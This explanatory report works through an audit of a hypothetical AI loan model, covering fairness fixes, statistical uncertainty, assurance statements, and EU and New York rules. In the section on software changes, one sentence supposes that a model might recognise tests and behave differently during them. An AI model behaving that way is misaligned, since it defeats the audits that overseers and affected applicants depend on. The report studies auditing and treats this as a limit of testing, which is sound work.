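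Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested how well fairness fixes work in this order. They used four datasets, including census incomes and the reoffending data behind the COMPAS dispute, and generated artificial records at 12 levels of privacy. They trained three types of model on those records and tried eight fairness fixes: three to the data, two to the training and three to the outputs. They repeated each experiment 20 times and measured the results on real people's records.

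Changing the model's outputs worked better than changing its data or training. The researchers scored each fix on how close it came to perfect accuracy and no gap between groups, then compared the best fix at each stage. The best output fix beat the best data fix in 72.8% of comparisons and the best training fix in 79.2%. They suggest this is because output fixes work directly on the model's predictions, whereas the others learn a correction from noisy artificial records.

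The benefit depended on the measure. Averaged over all the fixes, the gap between groups shrank by about 12 percentage points in true positive rates and about 9 in approval rates, but grew by 2 in accuracy. A retest that repeated only the measure the developers were trying to improve would not show this.

Two details limit how the lender can use these results. The most successful fixes adjust decisions according to group membership, so they raise the same legal problem as the lender's new threshold. The results also depend on the quality of the artificial records. Models trained on records generated by a second method remained much less accurate than models trained on real data, even when the privacy guarantee was weak, and no fairness fix could make up the difference.

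The researchers also used real records to adjust the output fixes, and the privacy guarantee did not cover those records. When they repeated the work with private records, output fixes still performed better. A lender that follows this order should check whether its privacy guarantee covers the records used for the adjustment, because a late adjustment on real customers' data can expose people whom the earlier step did not protect.

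### What to retest after each fix

Retraining produces a new model, so the auditors have to repeat every test of the old one. The known side effects of retraining help them decide what to test first and which tests to add. Other fixes don't change the model itself, so some earlier results remain valid.

| Fix | Earlier results that remain valid | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected or rebalanced data, followed by retraining | None about the model | All criteria, after a new search for duplicates between training and test records |
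| Adversarial training | None about the model | All criteria, starting with membership inference and the accuracy for each group |
| Private training | None about the model | All criteria, starting with the error rates for each group and robustness to manipulated inputs |
| A fairness penalty during training | None about the model | All criteria, starting with privacy attacks that use the old and new outputs together |
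| A new decision threshold | Scores, calibration, and attacks that use only scores | Approval rates, error rates, robustness, and what the old and new decisions reveal together |
| Review by loan officers | Results about the model alone | The final decisions that the model and the officers make together |
| Explanations sent to applicants | Accuracy, fairness, and robustness to random errors | Privacy attacks, copying of the model and manipulated applications, with the explanations available to the attacker |

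Sending an explanation, as in the last row, changes nothing in the model. But Duddu, Szyller and Asokan found that explanations make membership inference, model copying and evasion easier, because they reveal how close a case is to the decision boundary.

If the membership attack uses only the model's scores, its success rate is still 54.5% with the lender's new threshold, so the auditors don't need to repeat it. They do need to repeat the robustness test, because small errors in income now affect a different set of borderline applicants in group B. Suppose the repaired system makes 796 correct decisions on the 1,000 held-out applicants when their stated incomes contain random errors of 5%. Its accuracy is then 79.6%, which is still above the required 78%.

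If the lender needs several fixes, it should correct the data first, then retrain the model, and set the decision thresholds last. The order clearly matters here because retraining changes the scores, so a threshold chosen beforehand would no longer approve the same people. This is another example of the overriding conflict. For fixes made during training, there is too little evidence to recommend a general order, and developers may do better to train for several properties at once than one after another.

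The lender's developers should run quick checks on their own data after each change, so they can tell which change caused a side effect. The auditors should save the new applicants for a full retest after the last change. If the system fails that retest, the lender has to try another fix, and the auditors will need another set of applicants to test it.

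## How certain are the results?

The loan model had an impact ratio of 0.75 before the repair and 0.83 after it, and the required ratio is 0.80. With 200 applicants in group B, a ratio of 0.80 means 96 approvals. The original model approved 90 of them and the repaired system 100, so the first missed the threshold by six approvals and the second passed it by four. A different set of applicants could easily have reversed either result.

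Chance in who gets tested is one of four sources of error in an audit.

| Source of error | Example in the loan audit | Do more applicants help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | By chance, the 200 applicants from group B differ from future ones | Yes |
| Measurement error | The lender never recorded some applicants' group | No |
| Mismatch between test and use | Next year's applicants, or the live software, differ from those tested | Only if they come from the new conditions |
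| Unknown risks | Nobody thought to test some way of cheating the application form | Rarely |

A confidence interval covers only sampling error. An audit report with narrow intervals can therefore still be badly wrong.

### An interval for the impact ratio

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a ratio, auditors usually calculate it on the logarithmic scale. A ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so its errors are lopsided, and taking logarithms makes them more even. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

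SE(ln R) = √[(1 − p_B) / (n_B × p_B) + (1 − p_A) / (n_A × p_A)]

where R is the impact ratio, p is a group's approval rate and n is its number of applicants. Since n × p is the number approved, the original model's standard error is √(0.55/90 + 0.40/480), or about 0.083. The auditors multiply this by 1.96 to get 0.163, then add it to and subtract it from ln 0.75, which is −0.288. Converting the two results back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.64 to 0.88.

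For the repaired system, the standard error is 0.076 and the interval is about 0.72 to 0.97. This interval and the original model's both contain 0.80, so the auditors have not statistically established either the failure or the repair. The original model did fail the criterion, which applies to the held-out applicants, so the doubt is about future applicants. The repaired system's interval is also too favourable, because the lender chose the new threshold using the same held-out applicants.

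The results are still evidence. If the auditors knew nothing else about the model, they could estimate about a 78% chance that its true ratio was below 0.80 before the repair, and about a 30% chance after it. Both intervals also exclude 1, so the model very probably approves group B less often. Lowering the threshold can only add approvals, so the repair can't have reduced group B's approval rate, though it may not have raised it enough.

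Calculating the interval for the ratio itself instead of its logarithm makes little difference here. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a large-sample interval for the ratio. For the original model, that interval would be about 0.63 to 0.87.

The lender's other two passes are no more certain, because both intervals include values that would fail. With random income errors, the repaired system's accuracy is 79.6% (interval 77.1% to 82.1%), and the requirement is 78%. The membership attack is right 54.5% of the time (interval 53.5% to 55.5%), and the limit is 55%.

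### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When an interval contains the threshold, the verdict depends on a rule that the auditors and the lender should have agreed on when they set the criterion. They could go by the measured ratio alone. They could fail the model only if the whole interval is below 0.80, but then a lender could avoid failing by supplying very few records. Or they could pass it only if the whole interval is above 0.80, which rewards the lender for supplying more. The last rule is the safest for applicants but very demanding. With a measured ratio of 0.83, the lender would need about 3,800 applicants in each group to pass.

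The 0.80 figure is not a strict line in the American hiring guidelines it comes from. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A higher ratio may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. According to *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, applying the rule to samples misses many cases of discrimination and wrongly flags a substantial fraction of fair practices. For example, if a model approved 57% of both groups in the long run, a test on 80 people from group A and 20 from group B would put group B's ratio below 0.80 roughly 15% of the time. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) concludes that the rule is not an appropriate test statistic.

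The official standing of the 0.80 threshold is also in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines behind it are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal personnel agency, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the employment regulator has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. A lender can still adopt 0.80 as an agreed criterion, but it shouldn't present the figure as a legal safe harbour.

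*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes choosing between mitigation, collecting more data, monitoring and no action, based on the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of people in the group, and the costs of acting or waiting. In simulations, this reduced the average cost of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. The saving depends on the cost of each kind of mistake, which has to be assumed in a simulation. For the lender, a 78% chance of failing is probably enough to justify a quick change of threshold, but the lender might want more data before paying for a new model.

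### How many applicants are enough

The table shows how the interval narrows if the measured approval rates stay at 60% and 45%.

| Group A | Group B | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 800 | 1,600 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

Adding applicants from group B helps a lot at first and then very little, because the uncertainty about group A's rate remains. If group A stayed at 800, the auditors would need about 4,900 applicants from group B to bring the upper limit below 0.80, but if the groups were the same size, about 1,750 in each would be enough. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the required sample by the minimum number from each group rather than by the total.

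With 1,750 applicants in each group, the auditors would still have only a 50% chance of proving the failure, since half of all such samples would produce a ratio above the true 0.75. For an 80% chance, they would need about 3,600 in each. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test. With the lender's 800 and 200 applicants, the power is about 12% if the true ratio is 0.75 and 83% if it is 0.60. The audit could therefore detect a large disparity but was unlikely to settle a borderline one.

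The choice of test also affects statistical power. *FairTree* (2026) compared two ways of detecting that a model makes larger errors for one group. In simulations with 500 people, one test kept high power when the minority was only 20% of the sample, while the other had low power whatever the minority's share.

All these calculations assume that the applicants are independent. If several come from the same household, or one person applies three times, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent applicants would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect for language model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On one reading test, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 if the questions were treated as independent. That threefold difference is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions.

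*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) uses the impact ratio instead of significance tests because, with thousands of applicants, even minor differences become statistically significant. For example, if two groups of 100,000 people had approval rates of 60% and 59%, the difference would be statistically significant, although the impact ratio would be 0.98.

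### Many tests at once

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is nothing to find. If auditors run 20 independent tests on a model with no disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An audit that compares approval rates, error rates and calibration across sex, age and ethnicity soon reaches 20 tests.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, is below 0.0025. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, but it causes auditors to miss many real problems.

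The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Auditors rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with a limit of 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075, and so on. They find the last one that is below its limit and flag it and every result before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0006, 0.004, 0.007, 0.027 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditors would flag five results without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

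The first of those p-values is for the loan model's gap in approval rates, and the fourth is for its gap in true positive rates. The approval gap remains statistically significant after both corrections, but the gap in true positive rates, with an interval of about 1 to 19 percentage points, is not significant after either.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calls the false flagging rate. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that if no group has a real disparity, this rate equals the chance of at least one false alarm, because every flag is false. Overlap between subgroups, such as women and older women, could undermine the guarantee. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, in large samples, the guarantee holds for groups that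 don't overlap, and for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of falsely accusing the auditee but causes the audit to miss more real disparities, which is a poor tradeoff for a group as small as group B. Auditors can miss fewer of them by testing the few criteria agreed in advance separately from the wider search through subgroups. They can then apply a heavy correction to the search and treat any disparity it finds as a lead to check on new applicants.

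### Checking results as they arrive

The retest of the repaired loan system needs new applicants, who arrive over weeks or months. Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely. Ten evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, and further tests raise it more.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that auditors can check after every decision. They imagine a gambler who doubts that the model is fair and starts with $1. Before each pair of applicants, one from each group, the gambler bets a fraction λ of the money that the model will favour group A:

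new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(a − b)]

Here a is 1 if the model approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and b is the same for group B. With λ at 0.3, the gambler gains 30% when the model approves only the group A applicant, loses 30% when it approves only the group B applicant, and otherwise keeps the same amount. A negative λ reverses the bet. The method sets each bet using only earlier results.

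If the groups have equal approval rates, the expected gain from every bet is zero. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the gambler's money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditors can therefore watch the total continuously and declare the model unfair if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm however long they continue.

With approval rates of 60% and 45%, the best fixed bet would take roughly 135 pairs on average to show that the rates differ. To test the lender's criterion instead, the auditors would replace a − b with 0.8a − b. That would take about 2,700 pairs even with the best bet, because the ratio of the two rates, 0.75, is so close to the threshold of 0.80. Early stopping saves a lot of time only when a model is far from the threshold.

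Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit-default, census and insurance data. Repeated ordinary tests sometimes reached a result sooner, but only with false alarm rates above one half. Correcting those tests for repetition made them slow. The betting test almost always stopped earliest for a given rate of false alarms. The comparison covers only ordinary tests adapted for repeated use, so other sequential methods might do as well. A system has not passed just because its test has not yet stopped, and the gap measured when a test stops tends to exaggerate the true one.

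### Error bars for language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which adds a second source of chance to the choice of questions. Miller separates the two:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

where n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each. Repeating questions reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Auditors should average the answers to each question first, because counting all the repeats as separate questions would make the interval too narrow.

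Miller advises against the seemingly easier fix of reducing the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between questions. In a true-or-false example, removing the randomness tripled the variance between questions.

When auditors compare two models, or one model before and after a change, they should calculate the difference for each question and then average the differences. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions.

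The same method works for the loan model. Random income errors reduced the original model's accuracy from 81.4% to 79.4%. Both figures come from the same 1,000 people, of whom 40 went from correct to wrong and 20 from wrong to correct. The paired interval for the loss is 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, which excludes zero, so the loss is real. Treating the figures as results from two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, −1.5 to 5.5 points, which includes zero. Because the income errors were also random, the auditors should repeat the test with several new sets of them.

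### Missing group labels

Repeating a test does not correct missing labels. Sensitivity analysis shows how much a conclusion depends on what auditors assume about them. Suppose 40 of the 800 applicants recorded as group A had left the question blank, and the lender had put them in group A by default. The original model approved 16 of them and refused 24.

| Assumption about the 40 applicants | Impact ratio |
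|---|---|
| All belong to group A, as recorded | 0.75 |
| The auditors leave them out | 0.74 |
| All belong to group B | 0.72 |
| Only the 24 refused belong to group B | 0.65 |
| Only the 16 approved belong to group B | 0.83 |

The range from 0.65 to 0.83 includes 0.80, but the values at its ends are implausible. The original model would pass only if at least 10 of the 16 approved applicants and none of the 24 refused belonged to group B. That is hard to believe, so the failure on these applicants doesn't depend much on the missing labels.

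The repaired system's pass is less certain. It would become a failure if 7 of the 24 refused applicants belonged to group B and none of the 16 approved applicants did. That split is also lopsided, but less so, and people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their group. The lender could try to contact the 40 applicants and ask which group they belong to.

### When the test differs from the use

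The sampling interval describes future applicants only if they resemble the ones tested. Suppose a quarter of group B moved recently, and the original model approves 30% of the recent movers and 50% of the others, which gives the observed 45%. If recent movers became half of group B, its approval rate would fall to 40% and the impact ratio to 0.67, even though the model hadn't changed. If they fell to a tenth, the ratio would be 0.80. Auditors can publish results for subgroups like these so that the lender can recalculate the ratio when its customers change.

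The software in use can differ from the tested version even when the model file is identical. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and changed only how computers ran the models. A small change in arithmetic on one type of chip altered 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions, but it did not change any verdicts under the planned tests.

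Running models with much less precise numbers, as companies do to save money, had larger effects. A second language model, which classified people as employed or not, selected 54% of them instead of 45%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model passed an audit it had failed before, which allowed a gap of up to 5 points. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the less precise one had a gap of 5.4 points and failed again, so it had not clearly become fairer.

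In the first part of the study, the less precise versions changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the tolerance, and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it held for the second model under a rule fixed in advance, where 2 of 5 such verdicts changed and none of the other 15 did. They also found an exception when they tried a different decision threshold. A routine software change could therefore reverse a borderline verdict like the lender's 0.83, so the lender should rerun the held-out applicants after any such change. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, rerunning the same test can't reveal that mismatch.

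### Searching for unknown risks

Every method so far tests for a risk that someone has already named. In red teaming, experts try to make the system fail in any way they can. The lender might hire a fraud investigator, a former loan officer and a security specialist, and give them two weeks with a copy of the system. They might discover that splitting one salary between two income fields raises the score, a fault that no test of 5% income errors would find.

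Auditors can't easily tell how much a red team has missed. If 300 randomly chosen applications produce no failure, auditors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Red-team attempts are not a random sample, so 300 failed attacks don't justify the same conclusion. Auditors can partly solve this by using two teams that don't communicate. If the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same, the second team found half of the first team's faults. It may therefore have found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

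Koshiyama and colleagues place red teaming in the assurance stage, after mitigation. The advantage is that the experts attack the repaired system. But if they find a serious problem at that point, the system needs another repair and another full retest, so there is a good case for running a first exercise soon after the data and model inspection and a shorter one at the end.

### When to plan each analysis

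| Analysis | When to plan it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size, and the rule for borderline results | During scoping | A test that is too small can't settle the question, and a rule chosen later can favour either side |
| List of tests and the correction for them | Before anyone sees results | Auditors can't correct for tests that nobody counted |
| Sequential testing | Before the first new applicant arrives | Stopping early is safe only under a method designed for it |
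| Repeated runs of a language model | After a small pilot, before the main test | The pilot shows how much answers vary |
| Software configurations to compare | Before scoring | The auditee could otherwise choose the one that passes |
| Sensitivity analysis | After the main results | Only then do auditors know how much is missing and how close the verdict is |
| Red teaming | Time and access during scoping, attacks as the work proceeds | Each attack builds on the last |

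Auditors will think of some useful analyses only after they have seen the data. Zhang and Chu therefore label each of their analyses as planned before any run, planned before a later part of the study, or added afterwards. The lender's auditors could do the same, so that readers know which results hindsight might have influenced.

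## How do findings become an assurance statement?

After the retests, the auditors know the repaired loan system's error rates, but not how much harm those errors do. They still have to analyse the impact on people, judge the remaining risk, write and publish a conclusion, and say when it expires.

### Impact analysis

Auditors can assess impact twice. Before testing, they estimate whom the system could harm and how, to decide what to test. After testing, they replace the estimates with measurements and decide how much the results matter. Lam and colleagues do not count the first assessment as an audit because it produces an open-ended list of risks rather than the definite result an audit requires, such as a pass or a fail.

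Suppose the lender receives 20,000 applications a year from people like the 1,000 held-out applicants. The repaired system's errors would then have these effects:

| Harm | Who and how many | How bad | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing people who would repay | 2,240 a year in group A, 560 in group B | Delay, or a more expensive loan elsewhere | Mostly, if they can appeal |
| Lending to people who do not repay | 640 a year in group A, 160 in group B | Debt and a damaged credit record | Only over years |
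| Revealing who was a past customer | About a tenth of the people in the training data, if someone runs the attack | Loss of privacy | Not at all |

During scoping, the auditors ranked four risks, putting unequal refusals first and loans to people who cannot repay last. But such loans turn out to affect 800 people a year. After the repair, about 80 good borrowers a year in group B, down from 240, still lose loans because of the remaining gap in true positive rates. The early ranking was useful because it led the auditors to the larger gap, but they shouldn't reuse it to rank the results.

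The repair also has an impact, giving 200 more people in group B a loan each year, of whom 160 repay and 40 do not. No test can establish whether that is a good trade-off, so the auditors should show the numbers to the lender and, ideally, to people from group B. The figure of 800 bad loans may be too low, because the held-out applicants were all people the lender had once accepted.

### Judging the remaining risk

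A system can pass every criterion and still carry a serious risk. The loan model passes the privacy criterion, but the membership attack identifies a tenth of the training records with few false alarms, and nobody can make an exposed customer anonymous again. The auditors should report this risk prominently even though the model passed. A wrong refusal is easier to correct, and the lender could reduce the harm at little cost by letting a loan officer reconsider any refusal on request.

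The lender's managers, not the auditors, should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, reduce it further, restrict the system's use or withdraw it. The auditors, who might later have to audit that decision, should only record who accepted the risk, on what date and based on which figures.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

AI auditors can borrow two levels of assurance from accounting. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then state the conclusion positively, saying that the system meets the criterion. For limited assurance, they do less work and state the conclusion negatively, saying that they found nothing to suggest that the system fails the criterion. The negative statement can be true even if the auditors checked very little.

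For the loan model, limited assurance might involve reading the lender's own test report, interviewing its developers and checking the arithmetic. Reasonable assurance would require much more, such as rerunning the frozen model and tracing a sample of records back to application forms. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability, so a 95% confidence interval does not provide "95% assurance".

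Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditors test the system, from indirect verification, in which the auditee tests it and the auditors check the evidence. They consider direct assessment a better safeguard against rubber-stamping and indirect verification more efficient for large audits of companies with internal audit teams. Readers need to know which approach the auditors used, because a lender that runs its own tests has more opportunity to choose what the auditors see.

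Accountants also have standard terms for unfavorable conclusions. A qualified conclusion means that the criteria are met except in some limited respect. An adverse conclusion means that the failures are too widespread to be treated as an exception. If auditors cannot get enough evidence to judge, they decline to give a conclusion. The original loan model failed one of three criteria, which could justify a qualified conclusion. But if its training data had contained an input that reveals the answer, nearly every result would have been unreliable, and the auditors should have declined to give a conclusion.

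### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that connects evidence to a claim step by step. It shows the auditors' assumptions, so a critic can challenge one of them instead of having to accept or reject the whole audit. Suppose the lender claims that, over the next year, the repaired system's approval rate for group B will be at least 80% of its rate for group A.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Weak point |
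|---|---|---|
| The ratio was high enough in testing | 0.83 on 1,000 held-out applicants | The lender used the same applicants to choose the threshold |
| The group labels are correct | The lender's records | The lender counted 40 people who left the question blank as group A |
| Future applicants will be like those tested | A comparison with recent applications | More recent movers in group B would lower the ratio |
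| The live system is the tested one | Matching file hashes and 200 rescored applications | The lender could change the system the next day |

The claim depends on all four steps. If each were 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be 66%. If a step fails, the claim is left without support, though it may still be true.

The main danger is that people who want a particular conclusion will collect only evidence that supports it. Somebody who did not write the argument should therefore fill in the last column. Drafting the case during scoping also helps, because the auditors can still obtain missing evidence then. In this example, an early draft would have shown that they needed to reserve some applicants for testing the repair.

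### A conclusion for the loan model

The lender's auditors have not yet tested the repair on new applicants, so they might issue a qualified conclusion like this one:

> This statement covers the system that decides personal loan applications, using model 2.1 and the decision thresholds in use on 2 November 2026. It does not cover other loan products or whether separate thresholds for each group are lawful. The auditors ran the tests themselves against three criteria agreed in advance, with access to inputs, outcomes and group membership. The system meets the robustness and privacy criteria. Its accuracy with random 5% income errors is 79.6% (95% interval 77.1% to 82.1%; at least 78% required). The membership attack is right 54.5% of the time (95% interval 53.5% to 55.5%; at most 55% allowed), and it identifies about a tenth of training records with few false alarms. The impact ratio is 0.83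 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.97; at least 0.80 required), but the lender chose the threshold using the same applicants, so the auditors give no conclusion on fairness until they have tested new applicants. All three intervals include values that would fail. The auditors give reasonable assurance about the robustness and privacy results on these records, and limited assurance about robustness and privacy in use. The statement expires on 30 November 2027, or earlier if the model, thresholds, inputs or type of loan changes.

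The two levels of assurance reflect different evidence. The auditors reran the tests, so they can be confident about what happened on these records. They can say only that they found no reason to expect a failure with future applicants.

The lender needs a longer report with the individual findings, the fixes it tried and the failed tests. The public version should keep the intervals and the exception on fairness, because reporting only the ratio of 0.83 would be accurate but misleading.

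### The order in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets much of the sequence for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. It gives some duties to the provider, which develops the system, and others to the deployer, which uses it, so a lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market or into use. For credit scoring, the provider does this itself, without an outside body, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps: the provider verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and checks the design and development process. Providers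 of biometric systems must instead use a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor, if they haven't fully applied the recognised standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring.

Next comes a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which the deployer must complete before first use. The law firm Freshfields confirms that this duty covers creditworthiness systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six parts:

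- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will do so
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they might suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must take account of the provider's information about the system, so this assessment normally comes after the provider's tests but before the system is used. The deployer can therefore use it to weigh results as well as to set priorities. The deployer then notifies the authorities of the outcome and updates the assessment when circumstances change. Planning for monitoring has to start earlier, because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation that the provider checks in the conformity assessment.

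Lenders don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for credit scoring and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the earlier dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment.

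Systems already in use on the new date must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could avoid the requirements by launching its system before the new date, and would then have a reason to put off any repair that counts as a significant change.

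### New York's yearly audit

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) bars employers from using a hiring tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The employer must publish a summary of the audit before using the tool and keep the summary online for at least six months after the last use. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. The yearly audit requirement was still in force in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

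The law specifies a measure but no threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, confirms that the law does not require any specific action based on the results, though employers must still obey discrimination law. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking the audit rule. The law therefore requires a published measurement more than an audit, if an audit is defined as a comparison with stated criteria.

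The department doesn't let auditors estimate missing demographic data, which avoids the errors such estimates introduce. If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use other employers' records or test data. But the department hasn't set a standard for statistical significance, so auditors have to decide how much data is enough.

### Certifying a management system or a model

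A company can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, and accreditation bodies can also use it to assess those certifiers (ISO, 2025). The table of contents in ISO/IEC (2025) lists the stages in order: an initial audit, a certification decision, surveillance and re-certification. It also covers special audits and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate.

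The certifier examines the organisation's management system. According to IEC (2025), the certificates are for organisations that provide, develop or use AI. The lender could have earned one while its model's impact ratio was 0.75, as long as its procedures required it to look for and deal with such problems. A small lender with hardly any written procedures could be refused a certificate even if its model met all three criteria.

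The two kinds of certificate also expire for different reasons. A certificate for a model should name a version and lapse when the developers retrain it. A certificate for a management system can remain valid through many new versions, because it covers how the organisation makes and checks them. Under *Annex VII* of the AI Act, outside assessors examine the quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation separately. A customer who hears that a lender is "ISO certified" should ask what the certificate covers, and then ask for test results on the model.

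### Monitoring and re-audit

Because repayment records will cover only approved applicants, the lender should also track approval rates by group, the distribution of scores, missing incomes, the share of recent movers and the number of successful appeals.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. At 20,000 applications a year, about 333 people from group B apply each month. Even if the true impact ratio stayed at 0.83, chance alone would push the monthly figure below 0.80 about one month in four. The risk falls to about 12% for quarterly figures and below 1% for annual figures. A sensible plan would use monthly figures to look for sudden drops, and quarterly figures or a sequential test to decide whether to retest.

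European Union law may make it harder to repeat fairness tests that compare ethnic or religious groups. Providers can process data on ethnicity or religion to detect and correct bias only under strict conditions. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they must not give other parties access to it. An outside auditor may therefore have to watch the lender run the calculation, and the lender may need to collect the data again for the next audit.

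New York's rule sets an expiry date for audits but no threshold for how large a change to a tool would require an earlier one. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" but sets no yearly date. It makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, if the provider specified the changes in the original documentation. The lender's auditors should use both a yearly date and a modification rule, because a yearly audit can miss a new version released the day after it, and a rule based only on modifications can miss a change in the people who apply.

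| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The developers retrain the model | Repeat every test |
| The lender adds an input or changes a data supplier | Inspect the new data, then repeat every test |
| The lender starts using the model for another product, region or type of customer | Return to scoping, because the harms may be different |
| The model runs on new hardware or with less precise numbers | Rerun the held-out applicants and compare each decision |
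| The quarterly impact ratio drops below 0.80, or complaints rise | Look for the cause, then retest what it affects |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack | Repeat the privacy or robustness test with it |
| The law or the lender's definition of repayment changes | Revise the criteria, then test against them |
| Nothing known has changed for a year | Test new applicants against the existing criteria |

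### Audits as cover

Critics worry that an audit can give a company undeserved credibility. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that an inadequate audit is at best meaningless and at worst helps excuse the harm it should have prevented. One of its examples is the privacy assessments that companies commission under settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the same period. These assessments measured companies against their own goals rather than an outside standard.

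Facebook's civil rights audit shows that auditors need more than independence. The company commissioned the audit in 2018, and the auditors published a highly critical 89-page report in 2020. But they had no predetermined standard to apply and no means of enforcing their recommendations, and the company said it would not make every change they asked for. The audit covered policies more than algorithms, but a technical audit could end the same way.

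The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) makes a similar criticism of current proposals for outside assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and suggests that New York's law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. State auditors also called the law's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

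Lam and colleagues, who sell audits and so have an interest in the answer, reply that better rules can prevent much of this. They want public criteria, accredited auditors and published results. Public criteria are the best of these remedies because they would stop a company from being measured only against its own goals, as Google was. Accreditation can show that auditors are competent, but it also shifts the public's doubts from the company to its auditors, who then need auditors of their own. Lam and colleagues cite Power's name for this problem, a "regress of mistrust". ISO/IEC 42006 adds another layer of assessment, since accreditation bodies assess the certifiers, who assess the companies.

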